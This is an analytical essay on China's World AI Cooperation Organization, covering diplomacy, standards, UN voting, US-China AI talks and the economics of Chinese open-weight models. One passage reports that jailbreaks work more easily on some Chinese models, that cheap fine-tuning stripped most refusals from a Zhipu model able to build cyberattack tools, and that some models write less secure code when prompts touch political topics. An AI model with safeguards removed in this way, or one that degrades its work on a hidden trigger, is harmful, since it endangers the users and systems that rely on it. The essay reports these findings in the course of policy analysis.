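Eleven weeks earlier, in the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19 had described one way this kind of influence could work. He argues that institutions matter partly because they convene governments, train officials, set technical standards, coordinate research and build lasting networks. Over time this work shapes what people accept as international best practice. Best practice has no legal force, but officials writing a law or buying a system often start from it because copying a respected model is easier and safer than inventing one.

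The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* presents WAICO as an attempt to build a parallel governance structure outside Western influence. Caster also speaks of parallel institutions, but he thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing any existing forum. In his view, it only has to become a place where governments get used to China's approach, which they can then promote in forums that matter more.

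China has at least shown that it can get governments to join a body with no coercive power. The International Organization for Mediation, which China also backs, helps parties settle disputes but cannot impose a settlement. According to Xinhua's *China expects more countries to join IOMed on its first anniversary* (2026), the organization had 48 founding members a year after its establishment and had mediated some commercial disputes. The foreign ministry spokeswoman who announced this did not say how many disputes.

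Turning membership into a change in national practice is harder. Suppose an official from Zambia's technology ministry takes a course in Shanghai on approving AI systems for public use. To have the effect Caster describes, the course has to teach something distinctive, such as a checklist that covers risks to public order but not restrictions on speech. It might instead cover only technical subjects such as data preparation. Xi pledged 5,000 training places without specifying a syllabus. The official may also have taken courses from European or UN trainers, and so have several models to choose from.

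Once back in Zambia, the official has to be in the right post when the ministry drafts a rule, and the draft has to get past lawyers, other ministries and parliament. South Africa, a WAICO signatory, shows that a draft can fail for reasons unconnected with China. Its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026, weeks after the cabinet had approved it, because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African foreign-policy institute SAIIA, describes the withdrawal. The episode could also support Caster's argument, since a ministry with so little reliable material might welcome a ready-made text from Shanghai.

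Such a text would compete with other approaches to AI regulation. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, and Vietnam passed a law with risk tiers a year later. Both countries have since signed WAICO's agreement, but they had already structured their rules more like the EU's than China's.

A shared technical standard can become part of national rules more directly. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin explain in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that a government can make a standard compulsory for anyone selling in its market. It can also refer to the standard in legislation or public procurement, which makes a voluntary specification part of administrative practice. If Zambia's health ministry invited bids for software that reads X-rays and required a test endorsed by WAICO, companies that had already passed it, probably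 Chinese ones at first, would have an advantage.

The contract could still go elsewhere. The ministry might run out of money, an existing supplier might offer a discount, or a development bank paying for the project might insist on its own procurement rules. A standard that few other countries use also burdens the buyer, because fewer products meet it.

In 2003, China planned to require every wireless device sold in the country to include WAPI, a Chinese alternative to the security standard used in Wi-Fi. Zhu and colleagues recount that the United States and others called this a disguised trade barrier, the quarrel nearly became a World Trade Organization dispute, and China compromised. Wi-Fi became the standard worldwide, including in China, although WAPI remains compulsory in some sensitive institutions such as government departments.

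This is discouraging for WAICO, since China had a huge market and still could not establish the standard. But Wi-Fi had an advantage that AI rules often lack, because laptops have to connect to networks everywhere and so everyone gains from using the same standard. A rule about what a chatbot may tell users in Laos works even if Thailand has a different one. Rules of that kind could spread among WAICO's members more easily than hardware specifications.

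Caster's argument could still be right even if every stage often fails. Suppose the chance of success were one half at each of four stages: the course teaches something distinctive, the official gets to draft a rule, the rule passes, and another government copies it. One trainee in sixteen would have some influence abroad. These odds are invented and probably too high, but China plans to train a thousand people a year, and a few widely imitated laws would be enough. Such influence would take years to appear, and would be hard to attribute to WAICO rather than to China's own programmes.

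### Cyber sovereignty and the warning about Serbia

Caster's objection is to the practice that would spread. China's idea of multilateralism, he writes, rests on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state controls the internet and digital technology within its borders. In his view this means deferring to state control of information. It also makes "authoritarian tech stacks" look like a legitimate alternative to systems that protect human rights. (A tech stack is the set of layers, from chips and networks up to apps, that a digital service runs on.)

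China restated the principle in a position paper on 23 July, a week after the signing, and took it to the first meeting of a new UN forum on digital security. The paper uses the term "digital sovereignty". The Next Web quotes its statement that countries may "independently choose their paths of digital intelligent technology development", and notes that Xi's 2023 initiative already contained the idea. If the principle were applied consistently to the supply of AI abroad, it would restrain Chinese companies as well as American ones.

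Chinese officials describe digital sovereignty as a matter of access to technology. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*, Guo linked it to every country's right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently. He did not mention control of information.

Cyber sovereignty doesn't oblige any government to censor. Brazil could invoke it to defend a strict privacy law against American pressure, and Iran could invoke it to defend blocking websites. In both cases it weakens outsiders' grounds for objecting. This worries Caster, who thinks international human rights law should limit what states do online.

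The choice of forum matters to Caster for the same reason. He says China prefers "multilateral" processes, in which governments decide, to "multistakeholder" ones such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies, engineers and campaign groups also take part. WAICO's Council is made up of governments. Caster's organization, ARTICLE 19, is a campaign group that would lose influence in a multilateral system, so he has a stake in the question.

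There is good evidence that state control of information is spreading, but less that China is the cause. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Basu (2026) lists Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia among the countries that increasingly use internet shutdowns, content blocking or surveillance. He attributes the trend mainly to politics within each country, not to blind copying of China. Governments that want these tools can learn about them without taking a course in Shanghai. WAICO is more likely to make existing controls respectable than to introduce new ones, but making them respectable would still support part of Caster's objection.

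Caster warns Europe that the contest is not hypothetical, because Serbia signed along with "more usual suspects like Belarus and Russia". He thinks a European state lending WAICO early legitimacy should be "a wake-up call", and he urges Europe to watch which states follow. Georgia had already followed, four days before CEIAS published his comment.

But Serbia's signature is a poor guide to its future laws. Serbia hopes to join the EU, which would require it to apply EU law, including the AI Act. It also hosted the 2024 summit of the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD. Its government seems to want a place in both camps. Caster's warning is stronger as a point about appearances, because European signatures make it harder to dismiss WAICO as a club for China's usual partners.

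### The route through the UN

The UN is an influential forum and the obvious place for WAICO's members to promote a common position. On 21 May 2026, eight weeks before the signing, Basu predicted that China would probably use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance and then use that consensus to coordinate positions at the UN. He also expected WAICO to help China expand its network of AI cooperation centres, which already included one for BRICS in Shanghai and one with Laos. In the CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová similarly suggests that WAICO could give China a "standing constituency" for its positions at the UN.

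China has already done well at the UN without WAICO. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building. The United States supported it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, nearly four times as many as have signed WAICO's agreement. Basu credits the resolution to a Group of Friends of eighty countries and UN entities, which China co-chairs with Zambia, but he seems to have the order wrong, since China launched the group that December.

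The UN has 193 member states. If all of them vote, an ordinary General Assembly resolution needs 97 votes, and a resolution on an "important question" under the UN Charter needs two-thirds, or 129.

| Group | Votes | Share of UN members | Extra votes needed to reach 97 | Extra votes needed to reach 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO's 29 original signatories | 29 | 15% | 68 | 100 |
| The 38 in China's November count | 38 | 20% | 59 | 91 |
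| European Union | 27 | 14% | 70 | 102 |
| G77, including China | 133 | 69% | None | None |

The table shows why China would need the wider G77 to win a contested vote. WAICO's 38 founding members could not even block a two-thirds decision alone, because that would take 65 votes. The last row leaves out Palestine, which belongs to the G77 but has no vote in the Assembly.

The total in a UN General Assembly vote is often smaller than the full membership, because absent and abstaining countries don't count. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60 for a Russian-led resolution, supported by China, to start work on a UN cybercrime treaty. It adopted the treaty five years later. WAICO's 38 votes would have been nearly half of those 79, so its members could matter a great deal in a close vote if they voted together.

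But WAICO's members often disagree. In March 2022, when the UN General Assembly voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Serbia voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia and Belarus voted against. They may agree more easily on AI, particularly on proposals for more training and technology. A resolution defending state control of information would be harder for them to agree on.

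Some of the wording in WAICO's agreement already appears in other forums. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text that calls for stronger coordination of "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" while respecting national sovereignty. This closely matches a function in WAICO's Article 3. Similar language can therefore reach governments that stay outside WAICO, such as India's. But agreeing to a phrase in a joint text is easy and doesn't show that any government has changed its rules.

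Basu doubted that developing countries would line up behind China. He wrote that they had not backed the new institutions it was proposing, a claim that became partly out of date with the signing in July. He also thought they were unlikely to adopt a state-controlled vision wholesale, judging by the past decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy. That could still be true after the signing, because a government can join WAICO for training and technology and still want human rights safeguards. Basu believes many governments see value in both.

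He still thinks American policy has given China an opening. The Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy. At the start of 2026 it left the Freedom Online Coalition, which works on digital rights, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which works on training. Officials who want help with AI policy therefore have fewer American programmes to turn to, whatever they think of China's politics.

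### A precedent in the EU's AI Act

The OECD's definition of an AI system shows that a non-binding text can end up in binding law. In 2019 the OECD's members adopted a recommendation on AI that included the definition. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it used a different definition based on a list of techniques, including machine learning and statistical methods. Critics objected that the list would cover ordinary software. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the EU's governments moved towards the OECD's wording.

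The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, a month before EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act. Both texts define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. EU legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that they wanted the definition to align closely with the work of international organisations. Although the OECD has no power to impose fines, the definition now helps determine which products fall under a law with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

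This supports Milev's general claim, but WAICO is in a much weaker position than the OECD was. In 2023, 22 of the EU's 27 members also belonged to the OECD, so European governments were borrowing wording they had helped to write. They have no such role in WAICO. The OECD also had a finished definition ready when legislators needed one, whereas WAICO's Council has not yet produced any text.

Countries sometimes endorse non-binding texts written by groups they don't belong to. In June 2019 the G20, whose members include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. All five countries are now WAICO signatories. WAICO's guidelines could in theory spread the same way, but the first ones would have to compete with principles that its largest members have already endorsed.

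The precedent also only partly supports Caster's fear about state control of information. The EU took a definition from the OECD but decided for itself which uses of AI to ban and which to regulate strictly. WAICO's members could likewise adopt a shared definition or testing method and still disagree about censorship. Such a text is most likely to enter law in member countries that have no AI legislation yet and few specialists to draft it.

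## Semafor's comparison with China's conduct at sea

In his 4 August column *China's maritime playbook for AI*, Andy Browne (2026), China editor of the news site Semafor, compares China's efforts to win over developing countries on AI with its treatment of the Philippines in the South China Sea. The comparison gives governments a reason to distrust China, and those that distrust it are less likely to copy its approach to AI.

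Browne's column discusses the Shanghai conference and China's AI diplomacy in general but does not name WAICO, so using the comparison to criticize WAICO extends his argument. The extension is reasonable, because Browne distrusts China's talk of AI as a public good, and Xi has spoken of WAICO in the same terms. But Browne makes no claim about WAICO's powers or members.

### The Philippines' case and the 2016 ruling

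Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both China and the Philippines have ratified, a coastal state alone has the right to the fish, oil and gas within 200 nautical miles of its shore, an area called its exclusive economic zone. China also claims historic rights inside the "nine-dash line", a boundary on its maps that encloses most of the South China Sea, including parts of the zones of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei and Indonesia.

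In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs about 120 nautical miles from Luzon, the largest Philippine island. The Philippines began arbitration under the convention in January 2013, with the American lawyer Paul Reichler leading its team. China refused to take part, but the convention allows a case to go ahead without one of the parties.

The five arbitrators ruled unanimously on 12 July 2016 that China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the nine-dash line had no legal basis. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building an artificial island in the Philippine zone. They did not decide who owns the reefs and islands, a question the convention does not cover.

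The ruling binds both countries, but the convention has no means of enforcing it. China declared the ruling null and void the day it was issued. Swanström (2026) notes in *One Ocean, Many Currents*, a paper on Europe's maritime policy, that China's foreign ministry was still calling it worthless nine years later.

According to Browne, China then stepped up its intimidation of its neighbours. In July 2026 a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at Philippine boats taking fuel to fishermen in Philippine waters. Sailors from the two countries also fought with batons and oars around a disputed reef nearby. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, posted an AI-generated video showing the Philippines as a monkey controlled by the United States and Japan. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement that month, ten years and four days after the ruling.

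### From the sea to AI

Browne finds it ironic that Xi was wooing developing countries in Shanghai while China was bullying one of them at sea. He thinks the ruling's failure showed that strong countries increasingly get their way by raw power, and he expects the same in AI.

He therefore doubts that China will deliver AI to the world as "public goods". He argues that China could have shared the South China Sea's resources, but instead blocked its neighbours' oil and gas exploration, enforced seasonal fishing bans, and endangered marine life by dredging to build islands. The fishing bans are the weakest of these examples, because they also apply to Chinese boats and give fish stocks time to recover. The neighbours mainly object that China enforces them in waters that aren't its own.

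Browne thinks China wants to lead a coalition of emerging economies, supply them with open-source models, and lock them into depending on its technology. He contrasts this with the American-led Pax Silica.

He gives no evidence for the lock-in claim, such as a contract with punishing terms or a country that tried to change suppliers and couldn't. The events at sea aren't evidence for it either, because there China used force to take what its neighbours already had, whereas lock-in only works on customers who have chosen to buy.

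### Where the comparison breaks down

China has much less reason to keep other countries away from its AI models than from the shoal. Only one country can control a shoal, and Filipino fishermen can't catch a fish that a Chinese trawler has already taken. But if Kenya downloads a Chinese model, Senegal can download the same one, and China still has it too.

The Philippines also had no choice about whether China claimed its waters, whereas countries join WAICO voluntarily, can leave with a year's notice, and can keep any model they have downloaded. If China broke its promise of AI training, Lesotho would lose courses it had hoped for. That would be much less serious than the Philippines losing fishing grounds that already belonged to it under international law.

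Most of the governments with the most experience of China's conduct at sea have signed on to WAICO. Of the five Southeast Asian countries whose maritime zones overlap China's nine-dash line, only the Philippines is missing from the known signatories. Vietnam and Brunei signed in the same month as the clashes Browne describes. The four that signed apparently think they can cooperate with China on AI while resisting it at sea.

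A less comfortable explanation is that Vietnam may have seen signing an AI agreement as an easy way to stay on good terms with Beijing. Dutton (2026), in *Turning the tide*, an essay on China and the law of the sea, cites the scholar Lynn Kuok's view that China's southern neighbours may have to reach some accommodation with it. They cannot restrain China without help from a strong naval power, and Washington has responded only mildly to China's recent actions. If that was part of Vietnam's reasoning, China's pressure at sea helped WAICO to recruit. Nobody has produced direct evidence of this, and Vietnam also has ordinary reasons to want AI training and technology.

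### How dependence could still arise

Two older disputes would have supported Browne's argument better than the fights with batons and oars. During the 2012 standoff at Scarborough Shoal, Chinese inspectors held up shipments of Philippine bananas, citing pests, and much of the fruit rotted. In 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain near islands that both countries claim, Chinese exports of rare earths to Japan stopped for several weeks, though Beijing denied imposing an embargo. In both cases China seems to have used trade to put pressure on another country in a dispute about something else, and a country that relies on Chinese AI runs the same risk.

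How serious the risk is depends on what the country gets from China.

| What a country gets from a Chinese supplier | What it still has if the supplier cuts it off |
|---|---|
| A downloaded model | The whole model, but no newer versions |
| AI through a cloud service | Only the data it has copied elsewhere |
| Chips and servers | Working machines, until they need parts or software fixes |
| A loan to build a data centre | Whatever the builders have finished, and the debt |

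Suppose Zambia's tax office downloads a free Chinese model but has no computers powerful enough to run it. It rents space on a Chinese company's cloud, stores its records there, and trains its staff on that company's tools. Switching to another company would then be expensive, because the office would have to move the records, rewrite the software and retrain the staff.

The United States has recently shown how a government can use this kind of dependence. On 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Customers can therefore lose access to rented chips that still work. A developing country that relied entirely on American suppliers would run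 a similar risk, so the safest course is probably to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers.

China is not yet well placed to do the same with advanced chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but the American controls would make little sense if China could already make all the advanced chips it needed. For now, cloud services and loans are more plausible sources of dependence.

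None of this requires WAICO. A country outside it can sign a cloud contract with a Chinese company, and a member that leaves will still have its contracts and debts. WAICO's matching platform could lead to more such deals. WAICO could also reduce dependence if it helped members run open-weight models on their own machines.

### A closer parallel at sea

China's approach to the High Seas Treaty resembles WAICO much more than the clashes do, though Swanström does not make the connection. The treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, came into force on 17 January 2026. China ratified it only the month before. It bid to host the treaty's secretariat in the Chinese city of Xiamen, against Brussels and Valparaíso in Chile. It also offered to house the treaty's information-sharing system free of charge and to help pay for poorer countries and small island states to take part.

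Swanström explains that the secretariat's influence comes from its discretion over provisions that negotiators deliberately left vague, such as what counts as a marine protected area. WAICO's agreement also uses vague verbs such as "align" and "coordinate", so the staff in Shanghai who draft its first guidelines may have more influence than any single vote in the Council. Swanström calls China's bid effective policy and doesn't consider it sinister in itself, but he objects that China wants to help write the rules while refusing to be bound by those it dislikes.

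He also describes how China behaves inside two existing bodies. The Antarctic fisheries commission decides by consensus, and China and Russia have blocked three large protected areas for seven years running. China could not block a decision alone in WAICO, which can decide without consensus.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, is a more likely model for WAICO. China is its largest funder, and the United States is not a member. A specialist who has attended its meetings for years told Swanström's source that other delegates listen when China speaks and try to accommodate it. China could easily have the same influence in WAICO if it pays most of the bills, without needing force or extra votes.

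### Reichler on law and reputation

Browne also includes a more hopeful view from Reichler, who told him that China generally justifies its actions by citing the same laws it violates, even when this means "twisting themselves into knots". Reichler thinks it does so because its soft power depends on looking lawful. He is also encouraged by the growing number of cases that small and medium-sized countries are bringing on matters from genocide to environmental harm. Browne replies that this is little comfort to the Philippines.

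China keeps making legal arguments, as Reichler says, but Dutton shows that such arguments can support pressure as well as restrain it. In June 2026 a think tank inside China's Ministry of Natural Resources called for "reform and improvement" of maritime law to reflect the new balance of power. China has also used law to strengthen its claim to the Paracels, which Vietnam claims too. It has set up a branch of a maritime court on one of the islands and prosecuted ten foreigners who came there to fish. Dutton thinks they were most likely Vietnamese.

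Concern for its reputation should restrain China more in WAICO than it does at sea. China can hold Scarborough Shoal without the Philippines' approval, so a bad reputation does it little harm there, but it needs the consent of countries like Brazil and Indonesia to keep them as members of WAICO. If it used WAICO to bully one member, the others could leave, and China would lose much of what it gains from the organization. This gives members some leverage, provided they haven't already become dependent on Chinese suppliers.

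### Browne's forecast and the US–China talks

Browne also predicted that rivalry would limit the success of the AI talks that the United States and China planned for September. He saw no prospect of anything like an arms-control agreement on powerful models, because China would regard it as containment.

The two governments had been moving slowly towards talks for months. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that China had announced an AI dialogue after the leaders' summit in May, but that Washington had not issued a similar statement. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Those talks left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at that month's trade consultations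 the first dialogue on the subject, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The announcement came on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue seventh. The two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted analysts who said the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

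Bessent later set out more ambitious plans. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a channel is useless if nobody answers, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

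Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human, AsiaOne reported. This would be broader than the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the claim rests on Bessent's account. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, and does not mention military decisions. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the separate November round of the dialogue had taken place.

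Browne's forecast has held up so far. The two countries have agreed to talk, to warn each other and perhaps to keep humans in charge of major military operations, but have accepted no limits on the models they build.

His explanation has held up less well. He expected China to resist limits because it would see them as containment, yet most of the open resistance has come from Washington. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation while Xi called for coordination on safety. Xi risks little by taking that position while Trump opposes regulation, so it remains unclear whether China would accept real limits if Washington offered them.

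Some Chinese commentators have credited WAICO for the talks with Washington. Asia Times reported in July that they think the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was winning the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. This is unlikely because China had announced a dialogue two months before the signing, and Reuters reported the plans for September only five days after it. The two also have different subjects, since the talks mostly concern the dangers of the most advanced models and WAICO mostly concerns access to the technology.

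## WAICO as a channel for Chinese AI models

Some Western analysts think WAICO matters more for the Chinese technology that could reach its members than for any rules it might write. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China's models win support for its rules. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, expects WAICO to help Chinese AI enter new markets. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thinks China wants free models to become the world's default, but doubts that their makers can earn much from them.

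### Kimi K3 and China's bid to write the rules

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, unveiled its model Kimi K3 in the same week that governments signed WAICO's founding agreement. Chatham House's comment *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (13 August 2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would "lack traction" without models as good as K3. It reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranks third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two Claude models from the American company Anthropic. It also cites a *South China Morning Post* figure of nearly one billion cumulative downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family of models.

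K3 still has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its ranking is from August. It has probably fallen since then, because American companies have released newer models. Qwen's cumulative downloads have very likely passed a billion. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model hundreds of times and a single download can serve all of a company's customers.

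Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives more recent figures for Chinese models as a whole, taken from a congressional report of 20 November. According to the report, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. In the latest independent ranking reviewed for the report, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

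The 29 governments had presumably decided to sign before K3 appeared, though earlier Chinese models could have influenced them. But China's UN resolution on AI capacity building won broad support six months before DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese AI famous. China could evidently win support on AI governance without famous models, at least when supporting it required very little of other governments. Good models probably matter more for WAICO than they did for the resolution, since WAICO offers technology as well as principles.

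In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) go further than Chatham House. Like Hárs, they compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but they write that WAICO's "main provision is model access" rather than finance. They also point out that countries already have the models. The comparison fails on this point, because the bank can refuse a loan but WAICO cannot keep a published model from anyone. The six functions in WAICO's founding agreement also do not include supplying models. The closest is joint work on an open-source ecosystem.

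### Adoption outside WAICO

The United States has not joined WAICO, but its companies use Chinese models heavily. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who want to restrict this use. The chairs found that both startups and Fortune 500 companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

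Much of the detail comes from the companies themselves, so it is more reliable than the chairs' warnings. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and one of the models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny reports that Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, and that this became public only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model.

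Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that two companies that do legal work also use Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review that it used to do with Claude, and Harvey built its new model on K3. Singapore, which is also not among WAICO's known signatories, used Qwen for a model in its national AI programme, according to Cheung and Wang.

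WAICO membership is not necessary for adopting Chinese models. Cheung and Wang report quick uptake across Africa and Latin America, where most governments have not signed. But membership could still help. Airbnb has engineers who can adapt a model and the money to rent servers, while a ministry in Togo may have neither, so training and introductions to suppliers could matter much more to the ministry. No one appears to have compared the use of Chinese models in WAICO countries with that in similar non-member countries.

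The American case also weakens Chatham House's argument that popular models bring influence over rules. Heavy use of Chinese AI led the two chairs to propose barring it from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A government without a rival AI industry would have less reason to react that way, so the argument could still hold in much of the Global South.

### Norms that travel with technology

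In the CEIAS collection, Blablová calls WAICO mostly a "container" for China's existing projects with individual countries, and suggests it may be a mistake to start by treating it as a norm-setting body. WAICO could open channels for Chinese AI, and norms might then spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Michael Caster, in the same collection, puts more weight on officials' training and contacts.

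Some Chinese scholars hope for the same effect. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, who argues that countries receiving open models will "naturally accept" the standards and norms that accompany them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". The article does not show that any country has changed its rules this way.

A model can carry norms because its developer trains it to refuse some requests and answer others carefully. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that Chinese regulators concentrate on making AI output comply with state content rules and avoid politically sensitive topics. If Senegal's education ministry built a tutoring program on a Chinese model, pupils who asked about Taiwan might get evasive answers that no Senegalese law requires and nobody in the ministry chose.

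The ministry could retrain the model, since it would have the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining helps only users who notice the problem and have the skill to fix it, so a model's original behavior will often remain.

Those habits are only a small part of AI governance. A model's weights do not determine which agency approves medical software or whether a citizen can appeal an automated decision. Airbnb's use of Qwen has not brought Chinese rules into American law. Infrastructure is a more plausible way for Chinese rules to spread, because a Chinese company that builds a government data centre may also supply the security procedures and train the staff.

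### Weaker safeguards and shared testing

Blablová also notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models more vulnerable to jailbreaks than comparable Western ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a cyberattack.

Open weights create a separate problem, because users can train the refusals out. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes a test on the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Better training can make a model harder to jailbreak, but anyone with the weights can try to remove its safeguards, whichever country the model comes from.

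Another finding in the report matters more to an ordinary government buyer. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A buyer that tested a model only on neutral requests would miss this.

Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. Sharing the testing would make sense, since Lesotho, for example, can hardly afford its own laboratory for models as large as K3. There is also some interest in China, where Graylin and colleagues report that several people at the Shanghai conference brought up, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation like the one used for nuclear energy.

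Shanghai already has much of the expertise needed to test AI models. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on language models and models that also handle images. But the laboratory also receives government support and develops its own models, so it could end up judging its competitors. Triolo saw little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

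The choice of tests would matter as well. Graylin found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with regulations, which focus on content. A WAICO test with the same priorities might give a model credit for avoiding politics without detecting that it can write malicious software. Triolo is more hopeful and thinks Chinese work on safety has matured a great deal in a year.

WAICO could not order Moonshot or Alibaba to submit a model for testing. If members required a shared test for the AI systems they buy, companies would have a reason to take part, but the requirement would have little effect on models that people download.

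### Why free weights earn so little

García Herrero describes a strategy of making open-weight systems the global default. American labs charge premium prices for closed models and tie customers to their platforms, while Chinese labs release weights that anyone can run. The Chinese approach should appeal most to users who care more about cost than about getting the best performance. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. That ranking probably overstates their share of the whole market, because many large customers buy directly from American labs.

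But this approach takes away the developer's power to set prices. The maker of a closed model decides who may sell it and can therefore charge well above the running cost, using the difference to pay for training. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell the same model, unless the licence forbids it. These sellers don't have to recover the cost of training, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of chips and electricity, and the developer has to match it.

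The invented figures below show how much difference this makes if training cost $500 million and processing costs $1 per million tokens.

| How customers get the model | Price per million tokens | Developer's margin | Tokens sold before training is paid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, from its developer | $5.00 | $4.00 | 125 trillion |
| Open model, from its developer, with rivals selling it too | $1.10 | $0.10 | 5,000 trillion |
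| Open model, from a rival or on the customer's own machines | Varies | None | Never |

In this example, the open model's developer has to sell forty times as many tokens to break even. Airbnb and DoorDash are real cases of the last row. Both told the House investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). García Herrero adds that fierce competition inside China keeps squeezing margins, and that investors have sold technology shares even as the labs advance.

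But a Chinese developer might not have earned the closed-model price anyway. Cheung and Wang quote a product director at Zhipu who said the company has to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". (An API lets a customer's software use a model that stays on the supplier's computers.) Zhipu hopes free weights will make it well known and bring in paying customers later.

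Moonshot also gave up less than it might seem. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Other companies could therefore serve customers whom Moonshot would have turned away. A small company could not easily host K3, because even at half a byte per parameter the model fills 1.4 terabytes and needs at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips. But the large cloud companies could host it, and a few of them are enough to push down the price.

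Developers can recover some pricing power. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which produced the November report with the House's China committee, notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. The committees also say that leading Chinese developers cover heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. If so, the finances that worry García Herrero would depend on how long the Chinese government is willing to pay.

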